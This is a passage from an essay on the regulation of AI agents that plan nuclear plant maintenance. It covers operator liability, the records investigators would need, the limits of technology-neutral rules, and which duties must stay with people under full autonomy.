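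If an accident harmed the public, nuclear law in many countries, including the UK and Canada, would make the operator solely liable, whoever caused it. The operator can usually recover money from a supplier only if their contract says so or if an individual caused the damage on purpose. In the United States, a vendor could in principle be liable, but under the Price-Anderson Act the operator's insurance and an industry-wide pool, together roughly $16 billion, would pay on its behalf. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, but excludes nuclear damage that international conventions already cover.

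This suits the victims of an AI error, who needn't prove whether the fault lay in the model, the start-up's instructions or the engineer's review. But the companies best placed to improve the model would pay almost nothing after a nuclear accident. They would still have a reason to protect their reputations, since a start-up whose agent contributed to an accident would be unlikely to sell another. That incentive is weaker for the model supplier, because nuclear plants are a tiny market for it.

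### Records that would explain the decision

Investigators could reconstruct the March decision only if the licensee had saved the right records at the time. If they asked the agent in August why it chose December, it would answer fluently, but the answer would be very little evidence of how it made the decision. Running the agent again may not help either, because the plant's data have changed, the supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and language models can give different answers to the same input.

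| What investigators need to know | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| What did the agent know in March? | A copy of the readings, condition reports and schedules it retrieved, with times |
| Which agent was it? | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and settings |
| What did it do? | A log of each search, calculation and command, written by the surrounding software |
| Did the plan pass the independent checker? | The plan, the result of each check and the version of the rules |
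| What did the engineer review? | The name, the screen as it appeared, the documents opened and the time spent |
| What happened afterwards? | Later changes to the plan, test results and the removed bearing |

The first and last rows would help most in determining the grade in the example. If engineers can date the wear from the vibration readings and the bearing, they will know whether pump A was unavailable for five months or much less.

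Existing rules require some of this record-keeping. Appendix B requires records of work affecting quality, including who inspected or recorded what, but it was written in 1970 and doesn't mention model versions. The EU AI Act requires a licensee to keep logs for at least six months, but pump A's repair was postponed by nine. A licensee should keep the records at least until mechanics have opened the equipment and engineers have compared its condition with the forecast.

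Cost is not a good reason to avoid keeping these records. A reactor unit with 6,000 condition reports and 7,500 work orders a year would produce 135 gigabytes of data annually if each record took up 10 megabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. Protecting the records is harder because they are sensitive.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

The case for relying on existing rules is that they hold the licensee responsible for results. The pumps must work and the records must be accurate, however the plant plans its maintenance. A licensee can't avoid that responsibility by calling the agent a tool or an adviser. Such rules also continue to apply as technology changes, whereas an AI rule drafted in 2023 might have focused on classifiers that sort condition reports and overlooked agents that change due dates. The NRC's working group evidently saw little need for a new AI rule.

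However, faults in standby equipment can take years to show up as failures, so a rule that penalises failures will do little about a worn bearing that still passes its tests. Rules about process could act earlier, but the existing ones don't cover drift, model updates or training data. They also rely on people in unstated ways. When the NRC amended the Maintenance Rule in 1999 to make licensees assess risk before maintenance, it could assume that an engineer would be involved and would probably notice a nonsensical result. If software takes over, the plant can lose that protection without breaking any rule. The finding that most regulations don't specify a human role therefore helps developers but should concern regulators.

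Vague expectations also slow developers down. Dennis notes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. Experienced reviewers could make up for the lack of guidance, but the NRC is losing experienced staff. FedScoop reports above-normal attrition and a budget proposal for 2027 that would cut nearly 200 full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

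The working group's preference for guidance seems right for human-supervised agents, where a qualified person still performs the duties the rules depend on. It is less convincing for fully autonomous agents, because guidance can explain how to comply with a rule but can't add a new duty, such as telling the NRC before an agent starts to issue safety-related work without human approval.

### Full autonomy and duties written for people

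The licensee's duties as an organisation still apply when an agent is fully autonomous, because the licensee is responsible for its software as it is for its staff. Duties assigned to individual people are harder to transfer to an agent.

| Duty | Who holds it | Under full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk before maintenance (US) | Licensee | The agent can do the work; the licensee answers for it |
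| Direct the licensed operators (US) | Licensed senior operator | A person must stay |
| Appear in inspection records as inspector or data recorder (US) | Presumably a person | Unclear whether software can be named |
| Perform duties that may affect safety (UK) | Suitably qualified and experienced person | Conflicts with the plain wording |
| Sign the report on finished maintenance (UK) | The supervisor of the work | A person must stay |
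| Report a vendor's defect (US) | The vendor's director or responsible officer | A person must stay |
| Oversee a high-risk AI system (EU) | Competent person | A person must stay, but need not approve each plan |

The US rules on staff training list nine categories of worker whose training a licensee must manage, including mechanics and engineering support staff, but not planners. A US licensee could therefore automate planning with fewer legal obstacles than a British one, although a mistake would be just as dangerous.

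A licensee might fill the gap by making one manager accountable for everything the agent decides, but one person could not review every decision. The 13,500 reports and work orders above, spread over 230 working days, come to about 59 decisions a day, which would take nearly 15 hours to review at 15 minutes each. The manager could reasonably answer for how the plant tests, limits and monitors the agent, and for switching it off when its performance declines. Holding the manager responsible for not noticing pump A's bearing would mean punishing someone for a decision that nobody at the plant made.
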